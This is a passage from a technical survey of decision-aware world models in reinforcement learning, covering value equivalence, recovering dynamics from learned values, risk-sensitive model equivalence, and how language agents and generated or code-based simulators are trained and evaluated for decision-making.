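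Vakalis then trained models on one to four independent targets, and each model's latent states captured as many independent combinations of the numbers as it had targets. The same was true when the targets were values. But when the numbers were easy to see in every image, reconstruction captured them and a single reward was enough. A wider range of value targets therefore matters most for information that the model's other losses don't capture.

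### When the environment changes

A change in the environment, unlike a new goal, can make even a perfect model's transition probabilities wrong. For his doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Jonathan Balloch changed the rules of small gridworlds after agents had learned them. He compared Dreamer, the model-free method PPO, and his own system WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules, detects when they fail, and retrains its policy on the corrected rules.

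In one test, the key that opened a door changed from yellow to blue. Dreamer adapted first, followed by WorldCloner and then PPO. In another, harmless lava became dangerous, and Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, both ahead of PPO. But when dangerous lava became safe and opened a shortcut, Dreamer never found the shortcut, while WorldCloner did and adapted faster than PPO.

This is the self-confirming problem from the previous section. An agent that relies on the yellow key soon finds out that it no longer works, but an agent that avoids lava sees nothing new when the lava becomes safe. Dreamer learns from images, so the failure didn't come from a loss that counts only values. Exploration seems to matter more here. In separate tests of exploration methods, agents using some methods found a lava shortcut, while agents using others never did.

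### Goals that depend on risk

An agent's goal can also change while every reward stays the same. For example, an investor who used to maximize average profit may now want to avoid large losses. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand show that proper value equivalence is not enough for such goals.

Their example has one state and two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0, while action b gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. A model in which b's reward is also always 0 assigns every policy its correct value, which is 0. With γ = 0.5, the true return from always choosing b is spread evenly between −2 and 2, with a variance of 4/3. If the agent's objective is the average return minus the variance, always choosing b scores −1.33 and always choosing a scores 0. In the model both score 0, so the planner may pick either.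 If the objective is instead the average of the worst 25 percent of returns, always choosing b scores −1.5.

Kastner and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence guarantees the best policy in every environment only if the objective is an increasing function of the average return. For a broad class of other objectives, they show that the possible loss grows with the agent's aversion to risk.

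The proposed remedy, *distribution equivalence*, requires the model to reproduce the whole distribution of returns for each policy. A planner can then find the best policy for any attitude to risk. But finitely many numbers can't in general describe a distribution, so a practical version requires the model to match only selected statistics. If the goal is to maximize the mean return minus its variance, matching the mean and the mean square of the return is enough. In the example, the mean square of the return from always choosing b is 4/3 in the environment and 0 in the model, so the model fails this requirement.

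### Recovering the dynamics from values

Requiring a model to match more statistics or handle more goals reduces the set of acceptable models. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show that if a model must match the values for enough different goals, only the true dynamics remain acceptable. They use this result to extract a world model from agents that learned only values.

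For each goal g, such an agent has a reward function r_g, a policy, and an estimate Q_g(s, a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Let V_g be the value function of that policy, and let the reward depend on the state the agent reaches. Reaching state s′ is then worth

M(g, s′) = r_g(s′) + γ V_g(s′).

The Bellman equation sets the expected worth of the next state equal to the action's value:

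Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(g, s′) = Q_g(s, a), summed over all s′.

Q-learning estimates Q from experience of the environment's transitions. The paper's method, *P-learning*, keeps Q fixed and solves for the transition probabilities P. Each state-action pair has its own system of linear equations, with one equation per goal and one unknown per possible next state. In matrix form, the system is M p = q, where p lists the unknown probabilities and q lists the action's value for each goal.

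The number of solutions depends on the *rank* of M, which is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank equals the number of states, only one p fits. If it is lower, different models can give the same values, and basic P-learning ends at the solution closest to its initial guess.

In the earlier example, an action always leads to state B. If one goal makes states A, B and C worth 0, 5 and 10, the action's value is 5. An initial guess that assigns each state a probability of one third also gives 5, so P-learning leaves this wrong guess unchanged. If a second goal makes the states worth 0, 5 and 2, only the true transition to B gives the correct value, as the third section showed.

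### How many goals are enough?

When transitions are random, the main theorem requires at least as many goals as states. If rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range, M then has full rank with probability one. If an action can lead to only N known states, N − 1 such goals are enough, because their probabilities add up to one.

A deterministic environment needs far fewer goals. Each action leads to a single state, so q must equal one column of M, and we can identify that state if all the columns differ. One goal is enough to make them differ for almost all reward functions. In the example, if we know the outcome is certain, a value of 5 for the first goal means the next state is B. But in a maze with a reward only at the exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value and therefore identical columns. Adding a small random number to each state's reward removes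 such ties.

The proofs also cover approximate values. Let Δ be the smallest difference between any two columns of M, where the difference is summed over all goals. In a deterministic environment with m actions, the method finds every transition correctly if the total error in each action's values is below Δ / (2(1 + γm)). With four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is about a tenth of Δ.

Random environments have no such margin, and when two goals are similar, small errors in the value estimates can cause large errors in the estimated probabilities. Suppose the second goal values the three states at 0, 5 and 9.9, almost the same as the first goal does. If the agent estimates the action's value for this goal at 4.95 instead of 5, the equations give A and C a probability of one half each and B a probability of zero.

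More policies or discount factors can't always replace more goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states in which knowing the value of every policy at every discount factor for a single reward function is not enough to determine the dynamics.

If all the goals and policies of the robot with two doors ignore color, the columns for "red on the left" and "blue on the left" are identical. The values of such goals will not show how the colors change, no matter how many the robot learns.

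### FourRooms and a robot arm

Letcher and colleagues tested the theory in a version of FourRooms with 68 open squares. They trained agents on a small number of goals, extracted a model from the agents' values, and used it to plan for two new goals with unsafe squares to avoid.

| Version | Training goals | Result on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic moves | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy: half of all moves turn 90 degrees | 4 | Within about 1 percent of optimal |
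| Teleporting: four squares lead to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1 percent of optimal |

In the deterministic version, the team added random numbers to the rewards to remove ties. In the windy version, they built in the fact that each move leads to a neighboring square or leaves the agent in place. This reduced the unknowns from 68 to five, which matches the four goals. In the teleporting version, the method used 20 goals, far fewer than the 68 the theorem requires. It may have needed fewer because only four squares had random outcomes and because it required all probabilities to be valid.

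Letcher and colleagues then used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to move its fingertip to four positions, and no reward depended directly on how fast the joints moved. They extracted a model and trained new policies entirely inside it. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching a distant fingertip position, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds.

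Position goals can reveal speeds because the value of a state for a position goal also depends on the arm's current speed, which affects where its fingertip will be next. Door color doesn't affect the robot's old job, so the Reacher result gives no reason to expect a model extracted from the robot's values to include it.

The extracted Reacher model was much more accurate than the values it came from, with a normalized squared error of 0.00012 compared with 0.57. This may be partly because Q-learning makes values consistent across real transitions, even when they are still wrong. The extraction also started by assuming that the state barely changes in one step, a reasonable first guess for a moving arm.

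In MountainCar, the models extracted from two agents, one trained on positions and the other on velocities, were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Across 42 network sizes for Reacher, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. Letcher and colleagues have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments, and their theory does not cover agents that see only part of the state.

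### Must a general agent contain a world model?

P-learning needs an agent's numerical values. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem that needs only its choices. Their goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then the office", and a goal may offer several alternative sequences. The *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

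√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose it will try the move down from the slippery square 100 times, and the move works with probability 0.8. In each bet, the agent chooses between two goals, succeeding at most k times or more than k times, and its first action shows which it chose. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches when k is near 80, so dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate of the probability.

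For P = 0.8 and n = 201, the error is at most 0.04 for a perfect agent and 0.057 for one that succeeds half as often. For a rare transition with P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.003 even for a perfect agent, which is three times the probability. So an agent can be very capable at this depth without encoding much about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state doesn't have to encode the transition probabilities at all.

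When the method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Later work relaxed several of the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. Cifuentes's proof also needs only two alternative sequences per goal, whereas the goals in the original proof allow an enormous number. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also covers partly observed environments, provided the agent can restart after each episode.

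The theorem does not contradict value equivalence, because it applies only to agents with a very wide range of goals. MuZero playing chess has one goal and doesn't have to achieve others, such as "make this move 100 times and get a particular reply at most 80 times", so the theorem doesn't imply that its model must contain the transition probabilities.

The number of goals required is also large. Letcher and colleagues give it as the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is about 1.8 million for FourRooms at depth 100, compared with at most 68 for P-learning. But P-learning gets more information from each goal, because it uses numerical values for every state and action.

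Another objection is that an agent can contain a world model without using it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that an agent's policy encodes the information, not that the agent plans with it. They still argue that the theorem removes a main reason for preferring model-free training, because a general agent can't avoid learning a model. But the Reacher agent learned an accurate implicit model through model-free training, which suggests that needing a model is not by itself a reason to train an explicit one.

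Knowing the transition probabilities may not be enough when the environment changes. Suppose a light above a door is on exactly when the door is unlocked. An agent can pursue any goal in this building without knowing whether the light controls the lock or the lock controls the light. But if someone removes the bulb, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the door will unlock. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

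### The price of more goals

A value-equivalent model has less freedom with each independent goal it has to support. In FourRooms, each state and action has 68 transition probabilities, of which 67 are free because they must sum to 1. If the rewards are known, matching the values of one policy for one goal adds one constraint and leaves 66 free. Twenty independent goals leave 47 free, and 67 leave none, so the model then has to be as detailed as one trained to predict every next state.

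This count ignores other ways to narrow down the model, such as knowing that moves are deterministic, and it treats every number as equally hard to learn. But it explains why value equivalence suits a program that will only ever play Go better than a household robot whose owner may ask for something new every day. A model can leave out almost everything when it serves one lasting goal, but very little when it serves many unrelated ones, and a small model built for all of them may become worse at each.

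In many real cases, designers know something about future goals but not exactly what they will be. A designer who expects goals to involve positions and speeds can train the model on a few varied position goals, as in Reacher, and still leave out the color of the doors. If color might matter later, the designer can add goals that depend on it or train the model to predict it. Storing the original images is easier, but the robot will then have to retrain its model before it can find the red door.

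## Decision-aware models for language agents and generated environments

The delivery robot had one owner, who changed its goal once, but other world models have many users from the start. A developer may build a model that generates text, video or program code and let other agents train inside it. These agents can have different goals, so there is no single value function to preserve. Value equivalence is also defined for a chosen set of policies, and the developer can't list these in advance because the agents develop their policies by training in the model.

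Rich outputs also contain more irrelevant detail. Likelihood training on text sums the log-probabilities of all *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so a long menu on a web page contributes more to the training loss than the one price the agent needs. Some recent methods address this by fitting the model closely to one agent's decisions, while others keep a general simulator, which is harder to test.

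### Choosing which text to predict

A language agent is a language model that acts by writing text, such as a search query, and then reads the result. It usually receives a reward only at the end of a task, for a correct answer or the right purchase. ECHO gives the agent more to learn from by also training it to predict the text each action returns. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen et al., 2026) trains the agent to predict only the parts of that text that seem to matter for its next decision.

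Their method, DGS-WM, splits each result into units, such as sentences or the product cards on a shopping page. It then gives each unit c the score

s(c) = (1/|u|) log π(u | h, a, c).

Here u is the agent's actual next response, |u| is its length in tokens, h is the history and a is the action. The score is high if the agent would probably have written the same response after seeing only that unit. DGS-WM keeps the units that score more than half a standard deviation above the average for that result. If four sentences score −0.6, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.3, the cutoff is about −0.87, so only the first remains.

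DGS-WM also puts less weight on selected text that the model already predicts well. It multiplies the loss on that text by 1 − q, where q is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens. The weight is 0.1 when q = 0.9 and 0.8 when q = 0.2. The selection affects only the extra prediction loss, so the agent still reads the complete result when it acts.

Ran and colleagues tested two Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, on answering questions with a search engine and on shopping in a simulated web store. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or successful purchases:

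| Model and training | One-step questions | Multi-step questions | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, rewards only | 44.6 | 18.9 | 37.8 |
| 1.7B, predicting all text | 44.3 | 17.7 | 40.4 |
| 1.7B, predicting selected text | 45.8 | 22.1 | 43.2 |
| 8B, rewards only | 45.9 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
| 8B, predicting all text | 48.8 | 38.2 | 45.0 |
| 8B, predicting selected text | 50.1 | 40.5 | 47.2 |

The team also tested six other combinations of language model and learning algorithm on both kinds of question. Predicting all the text lowered the score in five of these twelve comparisons, while predicting selected text gave the best score in all twelve. With the smaller Qwen3 model, removing the selection step reduced the multi-step score from 22.1 to 20.3, and removing the weights reduced it to 21.7.

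The size of the multi-step gain is less certain than its direction, because the score is an average over four tests and one of them has only 125 questions. For the smaller model, twelve extra correct answers on that test account for 2.4 points of the 4.4-point gap between selected and full prediction.

The scoring rule also depends on what the agent wrote, right or wrong. A misleading sentence that led to a wrong answer can get a high score, and a crucial sentence that the agent overlooked can get a low one. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures correlation, not causation. The damage is limited because the agent still sees the overlooked sentence and can earn a reward for using it. But another agent couldn't rely on this model as a simulator, since that agent might need the text that the first one ignored.

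### Predicting only which option wins

A model can go further and not predict the course of events at all. Some agents do machine-learning work by writing many candidate programs, running each one and keeping the best. A single run can take hours, so newer agents ask a language model to reason about how two programs would run and pick the one likely to perform better. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *world reward model*, which returns only the probability that each program would perform better than the other.

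Let X be everything the agent knows before running anything, including the task and the candidate programs, and let η_k be the probability that program k wins, given X. A world model uses X to generate a predicted run and then chooses a program. The predicted run depends only on X and on random numbers, so it contains no new evidence about the real run. If this procedure picks program k with probability π_k, its chance of being right is

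Σ π_k η_k ≤ max η_k.

Suppose that, given the available information, program A has a 70 percent chance of beating program B. Always choosing A is right 70 percent of the time. A procedure that simulates runs and chooses A in 80 percent of cases is right only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent of the time. Without more information, simulating more runs or using a larger model can't raise accuracy above 70 percent.

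This limit applies to the best possible use of the information, which a real network may not achieve. Lee and colleagues note that working through a predicted run may help the network get closer. MuZero's tree search also gathers no new evidence about the game, but it was crucial to MuZero's strength in Go. Prediction can therefore be a useful calculation even though the theorem rules it out as a source of evidence.

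A second argument is that objective mismatch in training can reverse a choice. Suppose each run produces one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits. Program 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its irrelevant bits is 1 with probability 0.1. For program 2, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. If a small model has to use the same probability for all eleven bits of a program, likelihood training gives 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2, so the model ranks the worse program higher. The same model ranks the programs correctly if it is trained on the success bit alone.

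To test the idea, the team trained ForeCritic, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of programs labeled with the real winner. It picked the winner in 79.4 percent of 12,438 other pairs, up from 54.5 percent before training. It was right on 71.5 percent of the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it. Two general-purpose models from late 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, had scored 61.5 and 58.8 percent on the full collection from which these pairs came.

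ForeCritic was then added to three existing agents. In AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced the test runs during the search, so that only the final program ran. In ForeAgent, it replaced a language model that judged the candidates. Jev, a fast general decision model tested for comparison, picked the winner in only 56 percent of pairs.

| Agent | Minutes per task, original | Minutes, ForeCritic | Score, original | Score, Jev | Score, ForeCritic |
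|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 53 | 12 | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 62 | 8 | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 69 | 15 | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 |

These are averages over ten tasks with one run each, so small differences mean little. The large time savings are more convincing, and Jev's results show that a fast but inaccurate judge lowers the quality of the final program.

ForeCritic learned from thousands of real results, while the general-purpose models had no such training, so the experiments don't establish that predicting the winner is better than predicting what happens during a run. A fair test would be to train a second model of the same size to predict the logs of the same runs. Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to compare training signals at the same scale.

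Skipping the predicted run also has drawbacks. A predicted log might show a program running out of memory in its third hour, which an engineer could check and fix. ForeCritic generates no text, so an engineer can't tell whether a low probability reflects a bug, a poor method or merely an unusual style of code. ForeCritic also can't predict which program would use less memory unless someone collects new labels and retrains it. A predicted log may still be wrong, though, even if it is convincing.

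Lee and colleagues warn that a confidently wrong selector could steer an agent toward a harmful action without the check that a real run provides. They recommend running the chosen program anyway and sending uncertain cases to a real run or a person. ForeCritic's probabilities are accurate enough to make this practical. It gave its answer a probability above 90 percent for 38 percent of the pairs, and 95 percent of those answers were correct. But a rule that sends only uncertain cases for checking would miss the other 5 percent, because the model gave those wrong answers a high probability too.

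### Values for many goals

ForeCritic answers one kind of question. VPFlow, the planner by Hu and Xu from the sixth section, uses value targets for many goals at once. It treats any later state in a recording as a goal that the agent reached after d steps. With a reward of −1 per step, the value of the earlier state for that goal is

−(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ),

or −9.56 for a goal ten steps away at γ = 0.99. The training targets therefore don't depend on the agent's own value estimates, which removes the circularity that troubled the early value-aware losses. However, the targets measure the recorded route, which may not be the shortest.

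On 17 datasets that give the physical state, VPFlow reached its goals 63.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.9 percent for the best model-free method in the comparison. On 13 image datasets, the figures were 37.6 and 27.5 percent. Hu and Xu also added an extra loss to the version trained to match encoded states, to keep its encodings from collapsing. This improved its results but did not close the gap.

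VPFlow's goals vary, but each is to reach a given state quickly. A user who also wants the robot to stay away from people on the way would need other targets.

### Simulators written as code

A simulator for many users can also be an ordinary program. A language model reads a description of the environment and some recorded transitions, then writes code that computes the next state. The usual test is whether the code reproduces those transitions. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies programs that pass this test but lack a rule that rarely applies.

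If the rule matters in a fraction r of test runs, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

With r = 0.01 and N = 100, a program that lacks the rule but is otherwise perfect passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes 459 runs, or about 4,600 if the rule matters in only one run in a thousand.

A stricter comparison of the numbers doesn't help, because the program is exactly right wherever the rule doesn't apply. Testing on fresh runs helps only because it increases the total number of runs. If the language model writes the program from 100 runs and the developer tests it on another 100, there is still a 13 percent chance that the rule applies in none of the 200 runs.

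To measure the harm, Aguilar Martín used a cart on a track with a small reward on the left and a large one behind a wall on the right. A planner chose the cart's actions by trying many sequences in a program that simulated the track but left out the wall.

| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return with true rules | Return with wall omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
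| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 17.77 | 0.94 |

Using the faulty program, the planner kept choosing the same plan and drove the cart into the wall in every episode. It lost almost all the available reward because of an error that would not have shown up in most test samples when the wall was far away.

The cart's planner couldn't correct this overestimate by acting on it, as an agent that keeps learning could, because nothing updated the program. When Aguilar Martín let the planner record where a prediction had failed and avoid plans that crossed that point, one collision was enough to solve the problem for the cart and a pendulum. The remedy was less reliable in a two-dimensional task with sticky patches, where it failed in 7 of 20 episodes in the hardest setting. An omission that makes a good route look bad, such as a missing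 door, may never produce a collision, because the planner can keep avoiding the route that would reveal the error.

Reweighting the loss can't recover a rule that is absent from the data, because programs with and without the rule get the same score, as with a wall in the delivery robot's south corridor. A value-aware loss only changes how much each recorded collision counts. The missing rule has to come from the description, prior knowledge or new runs.

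Aguilar Martín also had GPT-5.4 and a smaller version write the programs from 40 runs and a description that omitted the wall. In 20 samples without a collision, every program passed the test but lacked the wall and led the planner into it. When the sample contained the missing rule, the models usually inferred it, with exact results in 105 of 111 attempts on the cart and pendulum. Four of the failures included a nonexistent second barrier that no data in the sample ruled out, so prior knowledge can also add false rules.

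The models did much worse when the rule applied to a region of a plane, such as a disc. They never recovered the region in 156 attempts, although in one version of the experiment a three-line least-squares fit found it in every sample. Newer language models may well close this gap, since the data contained the evidence they needed. But better reasoning alone can't reveal an arbitrary rule that is in neither the data nor the description.

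The amount of reward lost also depended on the planner. A second planner, which searched differently, lost no measurable reward with the same faulty programs because it seldom simulated crossing the barrier. Because the same simulator can be harmless with one planner and disastrous with another, a single accuracy score is hard to interpret.

### Testing a simulator for a declared use

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, propose that before developers test a simulator, they declare what it is for in a *decision contract*. The contract specifies the tasks, the kinds of policy, the form of the actions, how far ahead the predictions must hold, and the use, such as planning or comparing policies. As in value equivalence, a model's accuracy then depends on which policies and values it has to get right.

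They arrange existing tests in eight levels. The first four test whether a generated video looks real, matches a recorded future, follows the instructions and obeys physics. The other four test whether changing the action has the right effect, whether predicted rewards are correct, whether the simulator ranks policies in the right order, and whether using it improves decisions in the real world. A good result on the first four should not make up for failure on the others.

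Yu and colleagues also recommend measuring the *exploitability gap*. The tester optimizes a policy inside the simulator, then subtracts the return it earns in the real environment from the return the simulator predicted. If the predicted return is 18 and the real return is 2, the gap is 16. This test would probably have exposed the missing wall at once. With the wall at position 8, only about one random run in ninety reached it, but the planner drove into it every time. The gap is less useful for finding a route that the simulator undervalues, because the optimized policy will avoid it.

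Few developers report this gap. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers on simulators meant for robot decisions and found that almost none reported it and only about a dozen checked how well the simulator ranked policies. The most common evaluations were comparisons with recorded video and the final success rate of a robot. The success rate also depends on the reward model and the learning algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the quality of the simulator.

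There is still a good case for visual fidelity. Yu and colleagues accept that realistic video helps people find faults and filter generated training data, and that systems with video interfaces often need it. In some fields, visual fidelity may also be a good indicator of usefulness. It is much easier to test than usefulness, because comparing the effects of different actions requires returning a robot to the same starting state many times. But on two benchmarks that measured both visual quality and usefulness, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, better-looking video did not reliably mean a more useful simulator.

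Another argument for a general simulator is that a contract covers only the uses its developer foresees. As the previous section showed, a simulator for enough unrelated goals has to reproduce the true dynamics anyway. This is a reason to model the effects of actions broadly, but realistic images don't show that a simulator does so. Yu and colleagues describe a hypothetical video model that shows the same smooth, convincing grasp whatever command the gripper receives. A developer can train a simulator on everything it might need to predict and still test each declared use separately, with policies optimized for that use.
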